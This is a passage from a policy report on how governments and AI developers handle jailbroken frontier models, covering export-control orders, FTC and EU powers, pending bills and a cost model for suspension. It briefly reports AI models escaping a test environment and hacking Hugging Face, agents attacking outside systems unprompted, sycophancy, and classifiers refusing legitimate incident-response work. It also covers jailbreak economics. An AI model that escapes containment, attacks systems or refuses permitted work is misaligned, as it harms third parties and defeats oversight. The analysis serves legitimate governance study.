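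Judged by breadth, the government was more lenient towards the more serious finding. OpenAI says in the system card that it worries less about narrow jailbreaks because a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. If each exchange needs its own jailbreak, the attacker's effort grows exponentially.

This is only true if a failed attempt has consequences. Suppose a jailbreak works 90% of the time and an attack takes 50 exchanges. If OpenAI closes the account after one failure, the attack succeeds about 0.5% of the time. If the attacker can retry each failed exchange, the attack takes only about 56 exchanges on average instead of 50. A universal jailbreak is worse in either case, because the attacker doesn't have to find a new technique at each step.

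### Why the government treated them differently

The obvious explanation is that OpenAI knew about GPT-5.6's flaws and repaired them before release, and the public record supports the part about timing. When officials heard about Amazon's jailbreak, anyone with an account could use Fable 5, so they thought they had an emergency. Only those on a short list could use GPT-5.6, so officials could wait for more tests.

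The repairs explain less, because UK AISI expected to find more jailbreaks like the ones OpenAI had fixed. In talks with Anthropic, officials had reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, a standard GPT-5.6 would have failed. It is unclear whether they dropped the standard, never held it, or did not know what UK AISI had found. CAISI's own results might settle this, but they are not public.

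Cooperation probably mattered too. OpenAI accepted the limit, so the government did not need to order it. Anthropic had also cooperated before its launch by letting both governments test Fable 5, but the companies responded differently when officials asked them to hold back a model. OpenAI's choice was easier because it did not have to cut off any customers and had seen two weeks earlier what could happen to a company that resisted. OpenAI describes its decision as voluntary (Fortune, 2026). That is legally accurate, but OpenAI might have decided differently without Anthropic's example.

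There is also good evidence that the government was learning. In April it had let OpenAI release GPT-5.5 without a comparable request, despite the unconfirmed repair. By late June it was intervening before a launch instead of after one. On June 26, the day the preview began, it also allowed Mythos 5 to return to an approved list of American organisations, thus using the same method for both companies. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* cites a Financial Times report that the White House was speeding up work on a more systematic approach. Officials had improved their timing, but they still hadn't said publicly what test result would have kept GPT-5.6 off the market.

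The models' capabilities may explain why the government intervened. An official had said that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration, and Sol was at least close. OpenAI described Sol as competitive with Mythos Preview, Anthropic's model from April, on a test of turning known browser flaws into attacks. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, judged from the June card that Sol was well ahead of GPT-5.5 but short of Mythos.

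Outside tests gave mixed evidence that Sol was more capable than GPT-5.5. Sol completed The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated attack on a company, in 7 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10. If the two models were equally capable, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. The security firm Irregular found Sol equal to or slightly stronger than GPT-5.5. A milder response would make sense if officials thought Sol was less dangerous than Fable 5 without its safeguards, but they have not published a comparison.

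The treatment of other companies' models also suggests that officials were more concerned with capability than with safeguards. SpaceXAI made its leading model, Grok 4.5, publicly available in the same week as GPT-5.6, according to Cyprus Mail, and there were no reports of a government-approved customer list. FAR.AI jailbroke both Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the cost of a jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold across the four models it tested. The government had restricted the two models with the strongest safeguards. That is defensible if the other two could do much less damage once jailbroken, but a government concerned mainly with weak safeguards would have restricted the other two first.

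Politics is the hardest explanation to test. CyberScoop reports that Senator Warner was suspicious of the Fable 5 order partly because the administration had weakened other export controls, which made its sudden use of them against Anthropic look selective. The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that officials weren't only interested in punishing Anthropic, but it doesn't show that they would have been as gentle with Anthropic in OpenAI's position. OpenAI was reportedly considering giving the government a 5% stake at the time, as part of a proposal for other developers to do the same, but no public evidence connects this to the handling of GPT-5.6.

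There are only two cases, and they differ in all these ways at once, so nobody can tell how much each factor contributed. Timing and OpenAI's agreement to wait are enough to explain why the government didn't issue an order. It is still possible, on the available record, that hostility to Anthropic made the earlier response harsher.

### Later releases

The government continued to show restraint even after a much more alarming event. According to Spencer Fane, OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Experts quoted in Fortune (Nolan, 2026) thought the models might have reached the risk level at which OpenAI's own policy required it to pause their development.

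Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI had written that Sol could not carry out autonomous attacks from start to finish against well-defended targets. The incident is a reason to doubt that the tests before release had captured what Sol could help to do. It doesn't disprove OpenAI's statement, because a stronger model also took part and Hugging Face may not have counted as well defended.

The government does not appear to have restricted GPT-5.6 after the attack. Withdrawing the public product would not have fixed OpenAI's internal testing, where the attack began. But officials had forced Fable 5 offline over a demonstration on code with known and planted flaws, while they left Sol on sale after it took part in a real attack. In August, OpenAI released updated versions of Sol and Luna under the same safeguards, with no reported preview for approved customers.

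GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next major model, went through the new voluntary review, which is much less visible to the public. According to CBS News, Altman told Axios that working closely with safety institutes in the US, Britain and elsewhere would become more important as models improved. There is no public sign that the government chose Astra's first customers, as it reportedly did for GPT-5.6. It is also not public how long the review took or whether it led to any changes.

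On September 28, Britain's AI Security Institute publicly warned that in simulations Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. A search for jailbreaks could easily miss this behaviour, because Astra does it without being asked.

Anthropic's September upgrades of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 kept the June division between public and vetted users. Neither company's autumn releases seem to have led to another public confrontation with the government. The voluntary reviews may be finding problems early, or officials may have become more tolerant. Outsiders can't tell which while the results stay secret. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, has asked the White House to publish at least the framework it uses for these reviews.

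## Legal powers over a released model

No American statute gives officials a general power to take a dangerous AI model off the market. The Commerce Department took a model off the market in June 2026 by using export law, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive goods and knowledge from reaching the wrong people abroad. The European Union has had a power designed for AI models since August 2026. Britain has no such power. China has a broad one, which it uses mainly to control content.

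### Export controls by private letter

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. BIS can confidentially notify a single company by letter that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. It takes effect at once, without the public consultation that usually comes before a new federal rule. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The June 12 letter to Anthropic was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

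The legal trigger is easy to meet. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two provisions that Commerce cited. One covers exports that might serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Neither requires a test result or a finding that a safeguard has failed. The military-intelligence provision is an odd basis for this order, because it concerns a short list of countries and the order covered foreign nationals from everywhere, including Britain and Canada. (People with permanent residence in the United States don't count as foreign under these rules.)

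A developer gets no advance notice and no hearing. The Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the regulations, also exempts these decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, under which companies normally challenge federal agencies in court. A company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but those arguments are harder to win.

Under export law, BIS can only require a licence and then refuse it. It can't order a developer to build a better classifier or stop serving American citizens at home. In the Fable 5 case, the government got both anyway. According to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, the government's order led to a shutdown for everyone, and easing officials' concerns about the safeguards was the key to lifting the controls.

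### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The deemed-export rule, which the June letter invoked, applies when a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. If an engineer from India joins an American chip company and studies its designs, the company may need a licence even though the designs never leave the country. The rule plainly could apply to a foreign employee of Anthropic who works with the model's weights, but it is much less clear that it applies to a customer who types a question and gets an answer.

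Rozenshtein considers three things Commerce might be controlling: the weights, the model's outputs, or any access to the running model. The weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But a hosted model's weights stay on the company's servers, so a control on them would affect foreign employees but not ordinary users. Some of those employees might be needed to repair the safeguards.

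The government has a stronger case for controlling the model's outputs. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using other controlled items, and instructions for a cyberweapon might qualify. However, most answers from Fable 5 had nothing to do with weapons, so this theory supports a ban on all foreign use only if the safeguards let too many dangerous answers through. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether they did. Harvard Law Review adds that the letter named the models and did not mention particular outputs.

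In practice, the order restricted access, but Harvard Law Review argues that access is not a "release". When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that merely potential access to technology is not a release because it reveals nothing. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. A Fable 5 customer uses the model in a similar way and never sees its weights, design or source code.

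Commerce would probably reply that distillation can eventually give a rival much of what the weights contain, a danger Anthropic has often warned about. Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code, even though an expert can laboriously work backwards from it to the source code. The comparison helps Anthropic but doesn't settle the matter, because nobody wrote the exclusion with distillation in mind.

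Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* finds the government's case persuasive, because export controls have long covered intangible technology and the cautious course is to stop a possible export first and argue about the technical merits later. This is a better argument for giving Commerce the power than for concluding that it already has it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law doesn't cover such use, although legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt.

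Anthropic would have had another possible defence, since the regulations exempt software that its maker has distributed widely. But it would have been hard to argue this while also arguing that its customers never receive the technology.

Commerce once had a clearer legal basis. The Biden administration put the weights of advanced models on the list of controlled items, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025, about 13 months before the Fable 5 order. Sanctions law is another possible basis, because the Treasury already uses it to stop companies from providing some cloud services to Russia. One obstacle is an amendment that protects the free flow of "informational materials", which may well include a model's answers.

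No court has settled these questions. Legion Legaltech, a customer, sued on June 23, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the judge with nothing to decide. Anthropic does not appear to have challenged the letter in court. Ghaffary and Eastland report that it had filed confidentially on June 1 to sell shares to the public, and a long lawsuit over its main products would have been unwelcome. The controls therefore worked without anyone establishing that Commerce had the power to impose them, and the next developer to receive such a letter will also have to decide whether to challenge it in court.

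Export controls are of little use against open-weight models. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that these models have so far escaped export restrictions because nobody can contain them after publication.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes consumers substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Either test could apply to a developer that exaggerated its safeguards or ignored a serious jailbreak. Anthropic warned about jailbreaks when it launched Fable 5, which would make a deception case against the company harder.

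The FTC has to go through more steps than Commerce. It usually begins with a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena, which the company can ask the commission to narrow or cancel. If the company still refuses, the FTC needs a court to enforce the demand. To change what the company does, the FTC must then reach a settlement, win before an administrative judge or persuade a federal court. The company can appeal a ruling against it. In a 2021 settlement, the FTC required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete the face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures. That case concerned misused data, and the FTC has not tested whether it could get a model deleted or withdrawn for being dangerous.

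In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had sent demands to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and that the agency also planned to question senior executives under oath. Most of the incidents that prompted the demands involved AI agents breaking into outside systems during tests. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had suggested in September that a developer should be liable if agents it instructs in a security test end up hacking someone.

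These demands oblige the companies to hand over information but don't restrict any model. States can bring similar cases under their own consumer laws. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the day before the FTC's move became public, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

Prosecutors can act against people who misuse a model. The June executive order directs the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*), but it gives prosecutors no power over the model itself.

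### Bills before Congress

Several bills would replace these improvised measures with a legal power written for AI. The most detailed is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident with at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model would have to contribute by giving someone help with a weapon, by committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

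On a preliminary determination, the Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. Unless the danger was too urgent, the Secretary would first have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. A final order would need written findings and would last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court in Washington. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

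The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), would also allow narrower measures than a shutdown. The Secretary could restrict a model only for certain users or uses, or only while a specified safeguard was missing. Each order would have to include the criteria for lifting it and a description of any repair that could remove the danger, neither of which was in Lutnick's letters to Anthropic.

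It is doubtful whether the Fable 5 jailbreak would have met the bill's test, which counts help with a weapon only if that help is "not otherwise publicly available". Under the bill, Anthropic's main argument, that weaker public models could do the same, would therefore have been a legal defence. But the bill might not have shortened the shutdown, because a single provisional order could last more than twice the 18 days that Fable 5 was offline.

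The bill also leaves a gap, because federal officials would have to use its procedure only when they restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. The June letter gave a different reason, possible use by foreign military intelligence. A future Commerce Secretary might argue that export controls could still be used for that reason.

The draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on October 16, sets the same threshold but gives the decision to a judge. If Commerce concluded that a model posed an imminent risk of that size, it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency or official could do so, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.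 Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that independent evaluators would assess developers and report imminent risks to Commerce. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The main difference is that under the FRONTIER Act the model goes offline and the developer then argues for its return, whereas under Anthropic's draft it stays online until the government has convinced a judge. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this arrangement, but people with no stake in the company might want it too, because the June order cut off millions of people without any outsider first checking the government's evidence. Going to a judge need not be slow, since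 federal courts can issue temporary orders within hours in other kinds of emergency.

A third proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models it considers too dangerous, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Developers would have to build the technical means to do so. The department would consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have also drafted a bill on catastrophic risks.

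None of these is law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists that bill as pending in committee. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers over general-purpose AI models, a category that includes every frontier model. The powers, which the Commission exercises through its AI Office, took effect on schedule on August 2, 2026, seven weeks after the US government had shut Europeans out of Fable 5. A package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus delayed other parts of the Act. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, now start in December 2027 or August 2028.

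Outside experts can start the process. The Act created a Scientific Panel of up to 60 independent experts, and the Commission appointed its members in June 2026. They can formally alert the AI Office if they think a model poses a risk across the Union, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. American export law gives outside experts no equivalent power.

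*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how the Office's powers under the EU AI Act build on one another. Under Article 91, the Office can demand documents and information. If these aren't enough, or if the panel has issued an alert, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can include source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to meet its legal duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers commitments, the Commission can make them legally binding.

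The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission require measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Surprisingly, it sets no such condition for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. These steps need only be "necessary and appropriate", as any measure under the article must be. EU courts expect regulators to act in proportion to the problem, so the Commission would be unwise to recall a model over something a new classifier could fix, but the article doesn't require it to try the milder measure first.

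The Commission requests these measures and can fine a developer that refuses. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion. A withdrawal would apply only to the EU market, so an American developer could comply and still offer the model elsewhere.

Developers have more protection under EU law than under American export law. The passage of the Act reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* gives them the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product surveillance. That law entitles a company to reasons for a measure and normally at least ten working days to respond, though authorities can act without waiting in an emergency. A further regulation, in force since August 10, governs evaluations and fines. Before fining a developer, the Commission has to share its preliminary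 findings and consider a written reply, according to the text on EUR-Lex. The Commission can request corrective measures without first opening a fining case. Developers can challenge its decisions in the EU courts.

So far the Commission has used only its power to request information, sending its first formal requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to August 29. In one set, the Commission asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models on the market. In another, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. In September a Commission spokesman said it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control,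 and added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. The Commission was investigating incidents in which their agents had broken into outside organisations. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found the documents inadequate.

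Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's reply that the Act applies once a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. The Commission may have to defend that reading in court. A jailbreak of a model already on sale in Europe, like Fable 5 in June, would not raise this problem.

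It is unclear whether the AI Office could handle an emergency. Only 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* also calls informal technical dialogue with developers the Commission's "first tool of choice" and keeps the formal powers for cases where dialogue falls short. Starting with dialogue works better when a developer's paperwork is incomplete than when criminals are already using a jailbreak.

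### The United Kingdom

No British official has a statutory power to stop the release of a model or to withdraw one already released, whatever UK AISI finds. When the US government restricted Fable 5, British users lost access to it, and no British minister could have restored it.

Existing British laws cover parts of the problem. Under the Online Safety Act, the communications regulator Ofcom can fine online services and, in serious cases, ask a court to block them. The act applies to at least some chatbots, but its duties concern illegal content and material harmful to children, so it would be poorly suited to dealing with a model that is too good at finding software flaws.

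Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. By early December 2026 the government had not introduced a bill, even after announcing further AI protections in October.

### China

China checks AI services before the public can use them and keeps the power to suspend them later. The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. A company that offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion must assess the service's security and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, registration works much like approval, because a company that launches without it risks being shut down. The rules don't cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China.

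In China, a provider that discovers illegal content after launch must stop generating it, retrain or adjust the model, and report the matter to the authorities. If a provider breaks the rules, regulators can warn it, order it to correct the problem by a deadline or, if it refuses or the case is serious, suspend the service. They can also have foreign services blocked. A company can ask for an administrative review or sue under general administrative law, but it would be challenging a powerful regulator in courts that are not independent of the Communist Party.

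Regulators use these powers. In June 2025 the Cyberspace Administration announced that it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and chatbots, in the first phase of a campaign against misuse. There seems to be no public case of China suspending one of its leading models over a jailbreak. The system is better suited to policing political content and fraud than hacking, and regulators can't recall open-weight models, which include most of China's best models.

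### The powers compared

| Power | Who decides | Trigger | Possible orders | Notice and appeal | Use on a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Commerce Department | National security; foreign military use | Licence for exports and foreign users | No notice or hearing; limited court review | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |
| US consumer protection | FTC, subject to the courts | Unfair or deceptive practice | Changes in conduct; model deletion in some past settlements | Hearing or trial before an order, unless settled; appeal | Demands for information |
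| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Suspension or restriction for 45 or 90 days | Notice unless too urgent; hearing and court review | Not law |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Imminent catastrophic risk | Suspension | Government must convince the judge first | Not law |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Breach of duties or systemic risk | Repair, restriction, withdrawal, recall; fines | Normally a chance to respond; EU courts | Requests for information |
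| United Kingdom | Nobody | None | None | None | Voluntary testing |
| China's Interim Measures | Cyberspace Administration and other regulators | Breach of content, data or registration rules | Correction or suspension of the service | Administrative review or lawsuit | No known suspension over a jailbreak |

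## Choosing when to act and how far to restrict

A government that can withdraw a model still has to decide when to do so. Officials and developers usually have to choose a response before anyone knows how serious a jailbreak is. Withdrawing the model over a false alarm deprives customers of a useful product, but waiting lets attackers keep using a jailbreak that may be severe. Several responses are milder than withdrawal, and one of them is often the better choice.

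### From a private notice to a full suspension

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out most of the options, drawing on how security teams respond to break-ins. It recommends using mild restrictions readily and shutting a model down only when the evidence is strong. A follow-up, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), adds that developers can combine restrictions but need to set thresholds in advance and keep continuous logs.

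The mildest response is to notify the developer privately and set a deadline for repairs, which can be just days away for a hosted model. This doesn't burden customers, but it stops no attacks until the developer acts. A notice is enough if the jailbreak is minor or if nobody else is likely to find it soon.

The developer can also retrain a classifier to recognise the reported technique. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how few examples this takes. They gave several defences one example of each of six kinds of jailbreak to learn from, plus up to 1,000 variations on each kind written by a language model. The best defence, a retrained classifier, cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds by 99.6%, and of unfamiliar variants by 93.6%, while refusing only slightly more harmless requests.

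Blocking a jailbreak may also block more legitimate requests when the jailbreak looks like ordinary work. Peng and colleagues tested plainly harmful requests, but according to Moussouris, the wording that worked for Amazon's researchers was "fix this code".

Strict classifiers can seriously hinder defenders. After the July attack on Hugging Face, its staff needed AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Hosted frontier models blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers and finished in hours an analysis that usually takes days.

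Extra monitoring disrupts customers less, though it reduces their privacy. If the developer already keeps logs, its staff can search them for the technique within hours and close the accounts of people using it. This works against attacks that take many exchanges, but comes too late to stop a single dangerous answer. O'Brien and colleagues warn that staff who get too many false alerts may start ignoring the real ones. Monitoring can also show whether anyone is using the jailbreak, which helps the developer decide whether to do more.

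Developers can limit a function or a group of users just as quickly, if they built the controls beforehand. A cap on requests per hour slows a large campaign but not someone who needs one answer. Restricting the model to approved customers keeps out most attackers, but also many defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris writes that most organisations that need AI's help will never qualify for Mythos. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* points out that many developers who need such tools to protect their users are not US citizens, so a limit based on nationality excludes them too.

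Approved defenders also need time to use their access. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models release policies mathematically and counts a head start as useful only if defenders put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public gets the model. Suppose this takes defenders 30 days on average (an invented figure), and those who haven't finished have the same chance of finishing each day. Even if no attacker finds a substitute first, a given defender would have about a 35% chance (1 − e^(−13/30)) of finishing during a 13-day preview like the one for GPT-5.6.

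Returning to an older model removes whatever the new one added. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that an update to GPT-4o released on April 25, 2025, made the model flatter users and feed their anger and doubts, and that OpenAI began to reverse it three days later. The company had changed the model's standing instructions the night before as a quicker, partial fix, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2025). With a rollback, customers lose the newer model's abilities, and products that rely on them may break. A rollback also helps only if the older model is safer. Replacing Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 would have achieved little if, as Anthropic found, Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities.

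Full suspension stops everyone from using a hosted model and took only hours to carry out for Fable 5, but it also harms the most people. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown can break products that other companies have built on a model, and in some industries could lead to deaths. They recommend arranging backups for critical customers in advance. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientists, after three days, before many people depended on either. Fable 5 had been available for less than four days when it was shut down in June, so withdrawing an established model would probably cause more disruption.

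Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline in the country in 2023, which gives some idea of what users lose in a shutdown. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that software developers' productivity fell by 8.7% immediately afterwards. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that the drop was short-lived because Italians bypassed the block. Users could not bypass a worldwide shutdown in the same way, though they now have more rival models to switch to.

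Not all AI providers are ready to take these steps at short notice. *Beyond Training* (2026) looked for documented procedures for slowing access, suspending a customer, retiring a version and shutting down a whole platform, and found four vendors that offered them in part. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for response plans, tested in exercises, that cover when to revoke access or return to an earlier version. A plan should also specify who can decide. In a scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, the head of the security team shuts a model down before dawn without waking the chief executive, because the company's plan allows it.

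### A worked example

Suppose a developer receives a report about a hosted model and needs several days to check it. There is a chance q that the jailbreak is severe. If it is, attackers will do $1,000 million of harm a day, and otherwise they will do none. Suspending the model costs $20 million a day in lost use. (All these figures are invented.)

Waiting has an expected cost of $1,000q million a day, so suspending the model while the developer checks the report is cheaper if q is above 20/1,000, or 2%. Suppose the developer could instead impose a partial limit, such as sending all security-related requests to an older model, that would remove 90% of the harm at 10% of the cost of suspension. The partial limit's expected cost would be $100q million a day for the remaining harm, plus $2 million a day for the limit itself.

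| Chance that the jailbreak is severe | Waiting ($ million a day) | Partial limit ($ million a day) | Suspension ($ million a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 2.1 | 20 |
| 5% | 50 | 7 | 20 |
| 18% | 180 | 20 | 20 |
| 30% | 300 | 32 | 20 |

When q is 5%, someone choosing only between waiting and suspension would suspend the model, which costs almost three times as much as the partial limit. Suspension costs the least only when q is above 18%. On June 12, officials asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw Fable 5, and neither side seems to have proposed anything in between.

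The developer can also change its response as it learns more. It could impose the partial limit immediately, lift it if the check lowers q to 0.1%, and suspend the model if q rises to 30%. Costs build up daily under all three options, so a faster check saves money.

The best choice depends heavily on the estimate of harm.

| Daily harm if severe | Suspension beats waiting above | Partial limit beats waiting above | Suspension beats partial limit above |
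|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 20% | 2.2% | Never |
| $1,000 million | 2% | 0.22% | 18% |
| $10,000 million | 0.2% | 0.022% | 1.8% |

Two officials could agree that q is 5% and still disagree about suspension because one expects ten times as much harm. It would be hard to prove either wrong, since there is little experience from which to estimate the damage. The choice also depends on how much of the harm the partial limit removes. If it removed only half, suspension would be better whenever q was above 3.6%, and if it removed 99%, suspension would never be better.

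The estimate should include only the harm that suspension would prevent. If attackers could do 95% of the damage with other models, suspension would prevent only $50 million a day, and would be better than waiting only if q were above 40%. Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic ‘Fable’ saga proves* (2026) quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who assumes that other frontier models are at most a few months behind Fable 5 and open-source ones less than a year. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that Stamos, who led the open letter against the June order, argued that only the Mythos models could turn the kind of finding in Amazon's report into fully autonomous attacks.

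Restriction also delays some attackers more than others. Commey notes that a state agency or an organised criminal group may be able to steal a model, distil it or buy access through an intermediary, while small defenders often can't. Commey's baseline assumes that well-resourced attackers need about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and defenders about 1.43. On those assumptions, about 5% of these attackers and 3% of defenders would have a substitute after an 18-day suspension, rising to 61% and 50% after a year. A short suspension would therefore delay nearly everyone. As it lengthened, well-resourced attackers would gain a growing advantage over defenders, but it would still hold back opportunists, who have few alternatives.

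The cost of suspension should include defenders' losses. If defenders use the model to prevent $100 million of damage a day, suspension costs $120 million a day instead of $20 million. If the partial limit still costs a tenth as much as suspension, suspension is no better than the partial limit, even when the jailbreak is known to be severe.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Averaging harm over days works reasonably well for thefts and outages but badly for a biological weapon, because switching the model off the next day would not undo the damage. Peng and colleagues concede that rapid repair may not be enough when a single answer can do great harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company accepted many false alarms for legitimate biologists because misuse could be catastrophic. It is reasonable to act on a lower q in biology than in most of cybersecurity,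 since the developer can restore the model if the report turns out to be wrong.

But officials can justify almost any restriction by assuming a large enough catastrophe. If they put the possible harm at $1 trillion a day, suspension is better than waiting even when q is only 0.002%, and they could rarely be sure that q is lower than that. Officials who rely on such a figure should at least have to explain how the jailbreak could cause that much harm.

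### Copying after disclosure

The example also assumes that harm is the same every day, but harm can rise quickly once a technique is public. Suppose a severe jailbreak causes $1 million of harm on the first day, and the daily harm doubles as more attackers copy it. Waiting is cheaper than suspension for the first five days, but harm reaches $32 million on the sixth day and passes $1 billion on the eleventh. A finder who keeps the technique secret gives the developer time to use a milder response.

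Acting publicly can give attackers information. Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes work out how to exploit a software flaw from a public report or a patch. They can likewise infer from a model's sudden shutdown that there may be a jailbreak worth looking for, although they can't use it on that model until the developer restores access.

### Incentives to report and to act

If reports lead to shutdowns, some people who find jailbreaks will stop reporting them, since a business partner may sell the model or depend on it, and a security researcher may use it every day. People may also stop reporting if developers do nothing, or may publish the jailbreak to force a response. A quick but limited repair avoids both problems. No figures appear to have been published on whether jailbreak reports fell after the June shutdown.

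Developers may also become more secretive. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) cites an Axios report that Anthropic may have angered the White House, and helped bring on the order, by asking Moussouris to review Amazon's findings. The report's anonymous source said the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat". If that account is right, other developers may learn to avoid asking outsiders for a second opinion, which would make reports harder to check.

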